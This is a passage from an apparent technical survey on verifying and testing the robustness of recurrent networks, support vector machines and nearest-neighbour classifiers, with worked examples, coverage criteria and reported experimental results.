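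*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses a Lipschitz constant instead of sampling. Hamelbeck and Schiffer also used one for recurrent networks, but this method measures changes to the input in edits. Each certificate needs only one run of the network. The method certified 38.8% of news articles for one changed character and 13.9% for two. It applies to convolutional networks that read characters, not to LSTMs or tree-structured networks.

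Zhang's thesis extended ARC to a small single-layer transformer. With up to two duplications and two synonym substitutions, ARC certified 64.8% of film-review sentences for the transformer, compared with 58.7% for the LSTM. The thesis repeats the 2021 Tree-LSTM results unchanged.

### What if the parser is wrong?

ARC takes the parse tree of the original sentence as given and changes it by the fixed rules above, without running the parser again. In practice, a program would parse the edited sentence afresh, and replacing one word may make the parser group the others differently, producing a tree that the certificate does not cover.

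Even the original trees may contain mistakes. Zhu and colleagues report that an automatic parser produced them and that people labelled only the sentiment of the phrases. ARC's results therefore cover only the network, and neither the 2021 paper nor the thesis certifies a network together with a parser that can make mistakes.

A verifier could try to cover every tree that the parser might return. A sentence of 20 words has 1,767,263,190 possible trees with two children per node, but the verifier could borrow ARC's idea of sharing work and compute one box for each of the 210 runs of consecutive words. However, such a proof would require the network to give the same answer for every grouping of the words, including absurd ones. A network that met this requirement would make little use of grammar, and using grammar is the reason for choosing a recursive network.

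Voting could also certify a Tree-LSTM. The argument behind *RS-Del* works for any classifier, including a parser followed by a Tree-LSTM, so the guarantee would hold even if the parser made mistakes. However, the parser would have to work on the words that remain after the deletions, which with p = 0.9 is about two words of a 20-word sentence.

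## How are recurrent networks tested?

Testers can work with much larger recurrent networks than verifiers can. One example is DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser from Mozilla that passes 2,048 numbers from each step to the next. But testers have to decide which inputs to try and when to stop. Programmers often use a coverage criterion for this, such as the share of a program's lines that the tests have executed. Line coverage is little help with a neural network, because almost any input executes all the code that computes the output.

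*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. With a threshold of 0.75, the 10,000 MNIST test images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in each of three classifiers.

### What neuron coverage misses

Neuron coverage measures whether a neuron has ever been active, not when. If two sentences take a recurrent network's hidden state through similar values in a different order, the second adds nothing to the coverage.

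Neuron coverage can also be too easy to achieve. *RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) tried it on a language model with two layers and ten steps, treating each layer at each step as one neuron. This gave only 20 neurons, and four or fewer inputs were enough to cover them all.

Unrolling the network does not solve the problem, because the number of layers would then vary with the length of the input, and it would be unclear what a coverage percentage refers to (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018, *DeepCruiser*).

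### DeepCruiser: counting states and transitions

DeepCruiser first runs the network on training data and records the hidden state after every step. It finds the few directions, usually three, in which these states vary most, and cuts each into equal intervals. This divides the space into boxes, and the tool records which boxes the network visited and which box followed which. Unlike the automata learned for proofs, this model doesn't have to match the network's outputs, because it is used only for counting.

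Basic state coverage is the share of boxes visited in training that the tests also visit. Basic transition coverage is the share of moves from one box to the next seen in training that also occur in the tests. Du, Xie and colleagues define three more criteria, one for boxes just outside the region visited in training and two that account for the inputs received in each box.

For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number between −1 and 1, divided into four regions: A from −1 to −0.5, B from −0.5 to 0, C from 0 to 0.5, and D from 0.5 to 1. In training, the hidden state visited all four regions and made eight different transitions: A→B, A→C, B→C, B→D, C→B, C→D, D→A and D→D. The first test sequence produces the hidden states −0.8, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, so it passes through A, B, C and D. The second produces −0.7, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.6, so it passes through A, C, B and D.

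| Tests | State coverage | Transition coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First sequence | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| Second sequence | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| Both | 4 of 4 (100%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |

Judged by state coverage, the second test is redundant. But it doubles the transition coverage, and D→A and D→D remain untested.

DeepCruiser generates tests for DeepSpeech by altering recordings, for example by adding noise or changing the pitch, speed or volume. The words should stay the same, which is a metamorphic relation. The tool changes volume, speed and clarity at most once each, so that people can still understand the speech. If an altered recording increases coverage without causing a failure, the tool keeps it as a starting point for further changes.

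Du, Xie and colleagues ran the tool for 12 hours, starting with 100 recordings.

| Intervals per direction | Boxes visited in training | State coverage at the start | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% |
| 50 | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% |
| 100 | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% |

The same 100 recordings cover 26.1% or 5.5% depending on the grid, so a coverage figure means little on its own.

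In another experiment, Du, Xie and colleagues made 10,000 altered versions of recordings that DeepSpeech had transcribed perfectly. Versions that shared fewer boxes with the original tended to have more transcription errors. They call this correlation strong, but heavier distortion would probably both reduce the number of shared boxes and cause more errors. They evaluated only state coverage, so the experiments don't show whether counting transitions helps to find errors. They also did not compare the tool with the same alterations chosen without coverage.

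### testRNN: gates and longer patterns

Transition coverage counts only single steps, so the sequences A, B, A, C, A and A, C, A, B, A get the same coverage, although they make their four transitions in a different order. *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presented a tool for LSTMs that also counts longer patterns. The same researchers developed its measures further in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), whose revised version defines three criteria.

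- Boundary coverage checks, for each step, whether some test brings the average forget-gate value close to the highest value seen in training.
- Step-wise coverage checks, for each step, whether some test makes the hidden state change sharply from the step before.
- Temporal coverage adds up the entries of the hidden state at each step and follows the size of this sum over time. The tool cuts the resulting curve into five segments and labels each one low, medium or high. This gives 3^5 = 243 possible patterns, and coverage is the share of them that the tests produce.

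For an LSTM that reads handwritten digits row by row, a test set with full neuron coverage reached only 10% boundary coverage, 10% temporal coverage and no step-wise coverage.

The tool first makes random changes, such as adding noise to an image or replacing a word with a synonym. When these no longer increase coverage, it takes the test closest to meeting an unmet condition, makes random variants of it, keeps the best ones and repeats. A test fails if it disproves local robustness at a set distance.

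The table compares random changes with this guided search, starting from 200 inputs for each network. Huang, Sun and colleagues generated 2,000 tests for the molecule network and 10,000 for each of the others.

| Task | Step-wise coverage, random → guided | Failures, random → guided | Original inputs with a failure, random → guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 52% → 100% | 226 → 244 | 18 → 32 |
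| Film reviews | 40% → 58% | 308 → 367 | 88 → 97 |
| Properties of molecules | 100% → 100% | 812 → 834 | 190 → 194 |
| Actions in videos | 90% → 100% | 3,613 → 4,201 | 112 → 156 |

Guidance increased the number of failures by only 3–19%, even where coverage nearly doubled. The last column is more favourable to guidance, especially for digits, because failures spread across many inputs are more informative than repeated failures from a few.

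Huang, Sun and colleagues also compared testRNN with DeepStellar, the successor to DeepCruiser. Each tool generated 100,000 tests from 100 images of digits. DeepStellar found 1,588 failures when guided by states and 1,661 when guided by transitions, while testRNN found 1,830. But testRNN found 1,778 with random changes alone, so most of its lead came from how it alters images.

### RNN-Test: following the gradient

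RNN-Test uses the gradient to search for harmful changes. In an LSTM, the new hidden state h_t normally rises with the previous hidden state h_{t−1} and the cell state c_t. The search tries to break this relation by increasing

h_{t−1} + c_t − h_t,

added up over the entries and layers at a chosen step. A second term increases entries of the state that are close to being covered. For text, the tool moves a word's vector along the gradient and replaces the word with the nearest different one.

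Guo, Zhao and colleagues define two kinds of coverage. Hidden state coverage counts an entry as covered if it has been the largest in its hidden state vector. Cell state coverage divides the possible values of tanh(c), where c is the cell state, into five sections and measures the share of entries that fall into each. Both can be computed without the training data, but they don't record the order of states.

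RNN-Test increased DeepSpeech's average number of word errors on 20 recordings by 47%, compared with 21% for a standard gradient attack. Random noise reduced the average slightly. RNN-Test made the transcript worse in every case, the gradient attack in 90% of cases and random noise in 41%. Searching with only the coverage term made it worse in 40% of cases with hidden states and 55% with cell states. Most of RNN-Test's success on speech therefore came from the gradient search for unusual states. For a spelling corrector, though, cell state coverage alone succeeded in 78% of cases, slightly more than the full method.

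Guo and colleagues report that 70% of RNN-Test's tests on a digit LSTM were failures, compared with 3% for testRNN. But RNN-Test kept one test per image after a gradient search, while testRNN counted four per image. The testRNN figures also came from a different network.

Guo and colleagues added inputs found by RNN-Test to a language model's training data. Perplexity, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that follow, fell by 12.6% on the test data but only 1.2% on separate validation data. They had taken the sentences for their experiments from the test data. If the added inputs were altered versions of those sentences, the model had in effect trained on part of the test data, which would explain the difference.

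### When is a transcript or a forecast wrong?

Failures are harder to identify in transcripts than in labels because a transcript can be slightly wrong. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to correct the transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct text. DeepCruiser reports a failure if this rate, or a similar rate for characters, exceeds a chosen threshold. RNN-Test counts any decline in quality as a successful attack.

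In one example from Guo and colleagues, DeepSpeech transcribed a recording as "the shop as closed on mondays" and, after a faint change to the audio, as "the shop as close tan monas". Three of the six words changed. The first transcript probably contained an error ("as" for "is"), so a tester should count only the additional errors.

The right answer is harder to define when a model continues a text. RNN-Test replaced "Monday" with a dollar sign in "no it was n't black Monday", and the perplexity rose from 260 to 514. But the new sentence makes less sense, so its perplexity should be higher even for a good language model. The same problem arises with the spelling corrector, because an added typing error makes the task harder.

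Testing a network that predicts a number requires a tolerance, which is how far the prediction may move before the change counts as a failure. The molecule network in the testRNN experiments predicts how readily a substance dissolves in fat from a string that describes its structure. Several strings can describe the same molecule, so rewriting the string should leave the prediction unchanged. This relation is exact, unlike the assumption that a distorted recording still sounds the same. Huang, Sun and colleagues do not state their tolerance, which makes the 812 and 834 failures hard to interpret. The network's typical error on test data, 0.63, could serve as the tolerance.

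### Does higher coverage find more faults?

The largest study with evidence against coverage criteria is of feedforward networks. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each one separately on the results of three attacks, for a total of 100 networks. They compared eight coverage criteria with two measures of robustness and 15 measures of attack and defence. They found little correlation between coverage and robustness, and concluded that increasing coverage does not help make a network more robust.

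Guo and colleagues looked for a similar relation in their three recurrent networks and found weak or even negative correlations between coverage and the loss in network performance. This is a problem for a tool that uses coverage to guide its search. They argue that coverage can still lead the search to different inputs, even if the final coverage percentage is a poor measure of success.

Huang, Sun and colleagues likewise reply that coverage is meant to make tests varied, so it need not predict one particular kind of fault. For two digits, they measured how evenly the failures were spread around the original image, on a scale from −1 to 1. testRNN scored about −0.28, DeepStellar −0.45 and a gradient attack −0.58. But random noise goes in all directions anyway, and they give no score for random changes alone.

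Research on image classifiers better supports the idea that coverage finds different faults. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed an earlier finding that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones. However, retraining on the results of gradient attacks did not repair the faults that coverage-driven methods had found, so a tester who used only gradient attacks would miss some faults.

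*DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on state and transition coverage in recurrent networks. For each of ten combinations of dataset, network and method of grouping states, Golshanrad and Faghih generated 1,000 test sets of 1,000 inputs each and checked whether accuracy on the inputs that reached the covered regions differed from accuracy on all inputs. The difference was statistically significant in all ten combinations for basic transition coverage, but in only five for basic state coverage. This supports counting transitions, but it does not show that a test set with higher coverage finds more faults.

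Golshanrad and Faghih also trained a decision tree to predict the network's errors on digits and spoken commands from the path of its hidden state. Features of the final state accounted for 91% of the tree's predictive information, and features of the transitions for less than 8%.

Coverage may also become less meaningful when tests are generated to increase it. Huang, Sun and colleagues designed the first version of testRNN not to target the coverage criteria, to avoid what they called "gaming against criteria". The later version does target them.

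### Research and tools since 2025

Most recent work on coverage concerns other models. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists DeepStellar, testRNN and RNN-Test as the designs for recurrent networks. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (January 2026) re-examined a leading criterion for deep networks in general, so the dispute continues.

Other researchers test large language models. *RACC* (2026) proposes new criteria for testing their safety, because most of the older ones need too much computation and only five neuron-level criteria can be adapted. It also argues that harmful answers depend on the meaning of a request, which raw neuron activity captures poorly. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (October 2026) evaluates neuron coverage on transformers and cites DeepCruiser as the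 earlier method for recurrent networks.

The tools for testing recurrent networks show few signs of maintenance. The testRNN code is public, and *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) explains how to use it, but there is no clear evidence that it was maintained after that year. Guo and colleagues built RNN-Test on TensorFlow 1.3, a version from 2017, and promised to release the code on publication. The DeepCruiser team had not released its tool by mid-2019, though it later shared DeepStellar's code with the testRNN team. Golshanrad and Faghih published the code and data for DeepCover in 2024, making it the most recent starting point for repeating such tests.

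## How is a support vector machine verified?

A linear support vector machine computes a score f(x) = w·x + b from its trained weights w and bias b, and the sign of the score determines the class. A single division gives its exact robustness radius, whereas verifying even a small recurrent network can take minutes.

Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1). The score is 3·3 + 4·1 − 5 = 8, so an attacker has to lower it by 8 to reach the boundary. If each coordinate of x may change by up to ε (an L∞ ball), the most harmful change lowers both by ε. This lowers the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the radius is 8/7, or about 1.14. In straight-line distance, the score falls fastest in the direction opposite to w, by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance, so the radius is 8/5 = 1.6.

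In general, the radius is |f(x)| divided by the dual norm of w, the most the score can change per unit of distance.

| Distance | Dual norm of w | Radius | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (largest change) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1.14 | (1.86, −0.14) |
| L2 (straight line) | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 1.6 | (2.04, −0.28) |
| L1 (sum of changes) | larger of 3 and 4 = 4 | 2 | (3, −1) |

The division also works with several classes, if each class has its own linear score and the highest score wins. The radius is then the smallest value obtained by dividing the winner's lead over each rival class by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived this formula and showed that it is exact. They also found a fast way to account for limits on the inputs, such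 as a minimum pixel value. If the two numbers in the example cannot be negative, the attacker cannot use the point (2.04, −0.28), and the L2 radius rises from 1.6 to 1.67.

### What a kernel changes

With a kernel k, the score is

f(x) = a_1 k(x_1, x) + … + a_N k(x_N, x) + b,

where x_1, …, x_N are the support vectors. The trained weights a_i are positive for support vectors of one class and negative for those of the other. The linear kernel is x_i·x, so the whole sum collapses into one product w·x, however many support vectors there are. The polynomial kernel is (x_i·x + c)^d. The Gaussian kernel is e^(−γ‖x_i − x‖²), which equals 1 at the support vector and falls towards 0 with distance.

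The score of a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel rises around the support vectors of one class and falls around those of the other. The region with a given label may have indentations, holes and disconnected parts. Because the region is not convex, a search for the nearest boundary point may stop at one that is farther away.

A verifier can instead bound each term of the sum and add up the bounds. This is sound, but it ignores that all the terms depend on the same input. Take the score x² − x + 0.5 for x between 0 and 1. Its lowest value is 0.25, at x = 0.5, so it is always positive. Interval arithmetic combines the smallest x², at x = 0, with the largest x, at x = 1, and gets a lower bound of −0.5.

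For Gaussian kernels, Hein and Andriushchenko gave a guarantee similar to the Lipschitz certificate for recurrent networks. It divides the winning class's lead by a bound on how fast the lead can change. The bound holds only within a chosen distance of x, so the guarantee cannot extend any further. They compute the bound by summing a term for every pair of training points, and call it "not very tight" because they bound each term separately. The sum also takes a lot of computation, since the 60,000 training images in MNIST form 3.6 billion ordered pairs. They evaluated the guarantee only for the best settings of each training method.

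### How affine forms keep the input together

Researchers had attacked support vector machines by 2013, but the first dedicated verifier, SAVer, appeared in 2019. Ranzato and Zanella presented the tool, which is based on abstract interpretation, in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes SAVer as the only known verification method for these machines, though Hein and Andriushchenko's bound is older.

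Ranzato and Zanella explain the method with two input numbers, four support vectors and a polynomial kernel of degree 2:

f(x) = 0.000536(8x1 + 7x2)² − 0.00378(10x1 − 4x2)² − 0.000923(8x1 + x2)² + 0.00417(9x1 − 5x2)² + 3.33.

The input is (5, 1), and each number may change by up to 1. By interval arithmetic, 8x1 + 7x2 lies between 32 and 62, so its square lies between 1,024 and 3,844. Doing the same for the other squares and adding everything up gives a score between −9.23 and 12.74, so the score could be positive or negative.

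SAVer also writes the inputs as x1 = 5 + e1 and x2 = 1 + e2, where e1 and e2 are unknowns between −1 and 1. The first square becomes

(47 + 8e1 + 7e2)² = 2209 + 752e1 + 658e2 + (8e1 + 7e2)².

The last part lies between 0 and 225, so SAVer replaces it with 112.5 plus an error of at most 112.5. The other parts are linear, so SAVer can add them across support vectors. The e1 parts of the second and fourth squares could each shift the score by 3 or more on their own, but they have opposite signs, and the four e1 parts together can shift it by at most 0.68.

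| Method | Range of the score | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −9.23 to 12.74 | unknown |
| Affine form | 0.13 to 3.25 | proved |
| Exact | about 0.9 to 2.3 | yes |

The affine range differs slightly from the published one, which starts at 0.20, because the published calculation takes the minimum of each squared remainder over only the corners of the box. The true minimum is zero, at the centre, and the proof still holds with this correction.

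SAVer uses the zonotope idea from the verification of recurrent networks, but it collects the errors from all support vectors in one term instead of adding a new unknown for each, as an ordinary affine form would. The form therefore never has more than one unknown per input number plus one for the errors. For the Gaussian kernel, SAVer computes an affine form for the squared distance and then replaces the exponential with a straight line and an error margin.

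Intervals sometimes give a tighter bound than affine forms. In another example from Ranzato and Zanella, intervals give [−4, 16] and affine forms give [−6, 14]. Both ranges are sound, so the score must lie in their overlap, [−4, 14]. SAVer computes both ranges and uses the overlap. It also rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that its own rounding errors do not lead to false proofs.

### Ten classes and 45 votes

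Popular software handles more than two classes by training a two-class machine for every pair of classes, which makes 45 machines for ten digits. Each machine votes for one of its two classes, and the class with the most votes wins. SAVer bounds the score of every machine and uses these bounds to work out the fewest and most votes each class could get. It certifies the input if the winner's fewest possible votes exceed the most that any other class could get.

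This makes SAVer incomplete with more than two classes, even for linear kernels, where it is exact for two. Ranzato and Zanella give an example with five classes and two possible inputs. Class 1 wins with three votes at both inputs, but it loses to class 4 at one and to class 5 at the other, so only two of its votes are guaranteed. Class 5 gets two votes at each input, but from different contests, so SAVer's count allows it up to four and cannot rule out a win for class 5. The count doesn't record which votes occur together, just as intervals don't record which values occur together.

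### How much does SAVer certify?

Ranzato and Zanella tested SAVer on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. They compared SAVer with DeepPoly, a verifier for feedforward networks, on the first 100 test digits. The comparison used two networks, one of which was adversarially trained, meaning it was trained on inputs altered by an attack.

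| Largest change per pixel | Gaussian kernel | Polynomial kernel, degree 9 | Network with adversarial training | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

Clearly more robustness proofs succeeded for the support vector machines than for the neural networks. The difference in actual robustness may be smaller, because DeepPoly, the verifier used on the networks, is incomplete and may have missed some proofs because its bounds were too loose. The figures for the networks are also approximate, because Ranzato and Zanella had to read them off charts.

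On the full test sets, SAVer certified the largest share of images when the machine used the Gaussian kernel, and Fashion-MNIST was harder to certify than MNIST. The difference between the datasets was especially large when an attacker could set the pixels in a frame around the picture to any value, since the edge of a digit picture is mostly empty while clothes often reach the edge. SAVer was less often able to prove that the label stayed the same throughout the neighbourhood for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones.

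The certified share fell as the training set grew. Ranzato and Zanella attribute this to overfitting, but looser bounds could also explain it, because more training data usually means more support vectors, and a longer sum of approximations has looser bounds. Their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Pal, Ranzato and colleagues, in *Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines*, extended SAVer to data about people. Such data often contain categories, which software typically encodes as a row of zeros with a single 1. The smallest box around three such codes also contains (1, 1, 1), which would put a person in all three categories at once. Pal and colleagues added a representation that handles these codes more precisely, and used it to prove individual fairness, meaning that similar people get the same answer. When a proof fails, their tool searches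 for two similar people whom the machine treats differently. The proofs give a lower limit on the share of people treated fairly, and the counterexamples give an upper limit. The analysis starts from a trained machine, so it does not cover changes to the training labels.

### Putting a price on disagreement

*Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (Liu, Gu and Qin, 2023) applies a method for deep networks to support vector machines. It first rewrites the machine as a feedforward network. For a polynomial kernel, the network has one hidden layer with one unit per support vector, and each unit raises its input to the power d. A Gaussian kernel needs two hidden layers. The first squares the difference between the input and each support vector, pixel by pixel, and the second adds up the squares and applies the exponential.

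The verifier then looks for the lowest score in the permitted region, subject to the equations that connect the layers. It drops these equations but charges a price for violating them. The score x² − x + 0.5 shows how this works. Give the first term its own copy of the input, z, and charge a price p for any difference between the copies:

z² − x + 0.5 + p(x − z), with x and z between 0 and 1.

If z equals x, the charge is zero and the formula gives the true score. The minimum over all x and z is therefore never higher than the true minimum, whatever the price. It is also easy to compute, because z and x no longer interact:

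- With p = 0, the minimum is −0.5, the same as with interval arithmetic.
- With p = 0.5, it is about −0.06.
- With p = 1, it is 0.25, which is the exact answer and proves that the score is positive.

Liu and colleagues adjust the Lagrange multipliers step by step to raise the bound, and stop as soon as it is positive. With kernels used in practice, even the best multipliers may leave a gap between the bound and the true minimum, so a negative bound does not show that the true minimum is negative.

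Liu and colleagues compared the method with SAVer on 100 test images for each of four pairs of classes: the digits 0 and 1, the digits 4 and 9, ankle boots and bags, and shirts and coats. For linear kernels, the two methods certified the same share of images. For polynomial kernels, the new method did slightly better or no better, and for Gaussian kernels it did clearly better on all four pairs. This gain is useful because SAVer has to approximate most with Gaussian kernels. But the new method handles only two classes, and Liu and colleagues report no advantage in speed.

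### The cost of many support vectors

The number of support vectors tends to grow with the training set, and it affects the methods differently. A linear machine reduces to one weight vector, so the number doesn't matter. SAVer's computing time grows in proportion to the number of support vectors. For machines trained on up to 60,000 images, it takes a few milliseconds per image with intervals alone and at most half a second with affine forms. The time needed to compute Hein and Andriushchenko's bound grows with the square of the number of training points that have a nonzero weight. The dual method turns a machine with a Gaussian kernel, 1,000 support vectors and 784 input pixels into a network with 784,000 units in its first hidden layer, and the verifier may need millions of steps to adjust the Lagrange multipliers.

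A polynomial kernel of degree 2 is easier to handle because multiplying out the squares turns the sum into one quadratic formula. This made it possible to calculate the exact range in the table for the four-vector example by hand. For 784 pixels, the formula has about 308,000 coefficients, regardless of the number of support vectors. Finding its minimum over a box is still hard in general, and at degree 9 the number of coefficients becomes unmanageable.

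Another option is to approximate the kernel with a fixed number of random features. A proof would then hold only for the approximate classifier, so this makes sense only if that classifier is the one in use.

### The attacks of 2026

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues compared kernel methods with neural networks much more broadly in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (November 2026). Besides support vector machines, they tested kernel ridge regression and kernel logistic regression, which compute the same kind of weighted sum but choose the weights using a different training objective.

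They also developed a form of adversarial training for kernel machines that penalizes steep slopes of the score at the training images. Hein and Andriushchenko had proposed a similar penalty in 2017 and found that, on handwritten digits, it improved both accuracy and resistance to attacks.

Yadav and colleagues took 388 pictures from Fashion-MNIST that every model classified correctly. For each model and picture, they searched for the smallest change with which an attack succeeded. Kernel logistic regression with adversarial training was the most robust model by this measure, and it also came first on two other datasets. For the median picture, even ordinary kernel logistic regression withstood larger changes than two neural networks with adversarial training.

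These distances come from attacks, so they are only upper limits on the robustness radius. Yadav and colleagues state that the distances provide no theoretical guarantee. They acknowledge that the attacks, which were designed for neural networks, may make kernel machines look more robust than they are, but they consider this unlikely. To check, they repeated the tests with an attack that does not need gradients. It exposed false robustness in one group of random-feature classifiers but not in the kernel machines.

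The result also depends heavily on the training objective. On a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, with changes of up to 40/255 (about 0.16) per pixel, Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept an accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 16.2% for a Gaussian support vector machine and 28.0% for a convolutional network with adversarial training. However, logistic regression was less accurate on unaltered images than almost all the other models. On colour photographs, kernel machines were no longer more robust than a small convolutional network, which was about equally robust to L2 changes and more robust to L∞ changes.

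Earlier studies disagreed about whether Gaussian support vector machines are robust. Yadav and colleagues cite a 2021 thesis by Wang that found they are not, and attribute the difference in findings to tuning.

### Does a wide margin make a machine robust?

Training a support vector machine maximizes the margin. For a linear kernel, the margin is a distance between inputs, so every training example outside it has a guaranteed radius within which its classification cannot change. This guarantee does not extend to new inputs, which may lie much closer to the boundary than any training example.

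With a kernel, the margin is a distance in another space. A kernel implicitly maps each input x to a point φ(x) in a feature space with many more dimensions, where the boundary is flat. For the Gaussian kernel, two inputs at L2 distance r have feature points at distance

√(2 − 2e^(−γr²)).

This gives a guarantee. If φ(x) is at distance m from the flat boundary, and m is less than √2, the label cannot change until r reaches

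√(−ln(1 − m²/2)/γ).

For a feature-space margin of m = 0.5, the guaranteed radius is 0.37 when γ = 1 but only 0.037 when γ = 100, so the margin can't be interpreted without γ. Changing each of an image's 784 pixels by ε moves the image by 28ε in L2 distance. If every pixel changes by the same amount, the guarantee therefore covers changes of only up to 0.013 per pixel, even with γ = 1.

The true radius may be much larger. A Gaussian kernel maps every input onto the surface of a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, but the shortest path to the decision boundary usually leaves that surface and ends at a point that no input can produce. Yadav and colleagues likewise call an earlier training method that protects a ball in feature space "often over-conservative".

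In their measurements, smaller length scales, which correspond to larger values of γ, made kernel machines harder to attack, even though the formula's guarantee for a fixed margin shrinks as γ grows. The two are compatible because retraining with a different γ also changes the margin, and the guarantee is only a lower limit. Still, choosing γ by the formula alone would be a mistake.

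## How is a nearest-neighbour classifier verified?

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier consists entirely of its stored training points and, unlike a support vector machine, has no trained weights. It gives an input the most common label among the k nearest training points, usually measured by straight-line distance.

The predicted label is constant within each region of inputs and changes abruptly at the region's edge, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an attacker no direction to follow. Some attacks replace the vote with a smooth approximation and follow its gradient instead, but they may miss the nearest input with a different label. The regions have flat sides, however, which verifiers can use.

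### One neighbour

Suppose k = 1 and the classifier has stored the points (0, 0) with class A and (4, 0) with class B. The inputs equally far from both points form the vertical line x1 = 2, called the bisector. Every input to its left gets class A. The input (1, 1) is at distance 1 from the bisector, so its robustness radius is 1.

An obvious attack moves the input straight towards the class B point. The input crosses the bisector at (2, 0.67), after a distance of 1.05, which is slightly more than necessary. An earlier paper had claimed that the nearest input with a different label always lies on such a line. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed that this is false and that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large.

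With a second class A point at (4, 1), an input gets label B only if it is nearer to (4, 0) than to both class A points, which means x1 is at least 2 and x2 is at most 0.5. The nearest such input to (1, 1) is the corner (2, 0.5), at distance 1.12. The straight-line attack reaches label B only at distance 1.58.

Another class B point at (0, 6) gives the attacker a second target. The nearest input that is closer to it than to the class A points is (1, 3), at distance 2. The radius is the smaller of the two distances, 1.12.

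The general method works the same way. Let z be the input, p_i a stored point of its current class and p_j a stored point of another class. A change δ brings the input at least as near to p_j as to p_i if

‖z + δ − p_j‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − p_i‖².

The term ‖z + δ‖² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves a condition that is linear in δ:

δ·(p_j − p_i) ≥ (‖z − p_j‖² − ‖z − p_i‖²)/2.

For each p_j, the verifier finds the shortest δ that satisfies this condition for every p_i. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. If changes are measured in the L1 or L∞ norm, it is a linear program. The length of the shortest δ across all p_j is the exact radius. The calculation takes polynomial time, whereas the corresponding problem for ReLU networks is NP-hard.

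The calculation also finds the nearest input with a different label, which can serve as a "counterfactual explanation" of what would have changed the answer. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) studies such explanations theoretically.

### 54,000 problems for one digit

In MNIST, about 54,000 of the 60,000 training digits belong to a different class from any given test digit, and each gives a convex problem. A commercial solver took 20 seconds to solve a single problem with 6,000 stored points.

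Wang, Liu and colleagues found a way to skip nearly all of them. To get nearer to p_j than to p_i, the input must at least reach their bisector, which is at distance

(‖z − p_j‖² − ‖z − p_i‖²) / (2‖p_j − p_i‖).

For the first two points in the example, this distance is (10 − 2)/(2·4) = 1. The largest such distance over all p_i is a lower bound on the answer to the problem for p_j. If the solver has already found an input with a different label at a distance smaller than this bound, solving the problem for p_j cannot produce a closer one, so the method can skip it. By starting with the nearest p_j, the method had to solve only 2.5 problems per digit on average.

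The smallest of these lower bounds is a certificate and can be computed without a solver. This is a simple case of the dual method for support vector machines, in which only one dual variable at a time is positive. With the class A point at (4, 1), the bound is 1 instead of the exact 1.12, because it does not account for the corner where two bisectors meet.

The table gives average L2 distances for 100 correctly classified test images from each dataset, with the total time.

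| Method | MNIST | Time | Fashion-MNIST | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 1.370 | 102 s | 1.073 | 101 s |
| Exact radius | 1.491 | 178 s | 1.128 | 131 s |
| Attack on a smooth substitute | 1.616 | 164 s | 1.264 | 146 s |
| Straight-line attack | 1.851 | 145 s | 1.446 | 116 s |

Computing the exact answer takes less than two seconds per image, hardly longer than running the attacks. The lower bound is at most 8% below the exact answer, a far smaller gap than POPQORN's for LSTMs.

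Wang, Liu and colleagues also compared the one-neighbour classifier with a convolutional network, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. On MNIST, the classifier was provably correct under all such changes for 73% of the test digits. The network withstood an attack on 18% of the digits, but the verifier could not certify it on any. On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier was provably correct for 22% of the test images and the network withstood the attack on 18%, again with none certified.

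The network seems to have had no training for robustness. Such training would have made the comparison fairer. On unaltered images, the network was more accurate than the one-neighbour classifier, by 2 percentage points on MNIST and 14 on Fashion-MNIST. Wang, Liu and colleagues do not claim that the one-neighbour classifier is the better model, and they note that it would be inaccurate on more complex photographs.

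### Why more neighbours are harder

With k = 3 and two classes, the label changes to B when at least two of the three nearest points belong to B. The attacker can choose any two class B points to bring into the top three, and any one class A point that may stay there. Each choice gives a separate convex problem, and with 30,000 stored points in each class, there are more than 13 trillion choices.

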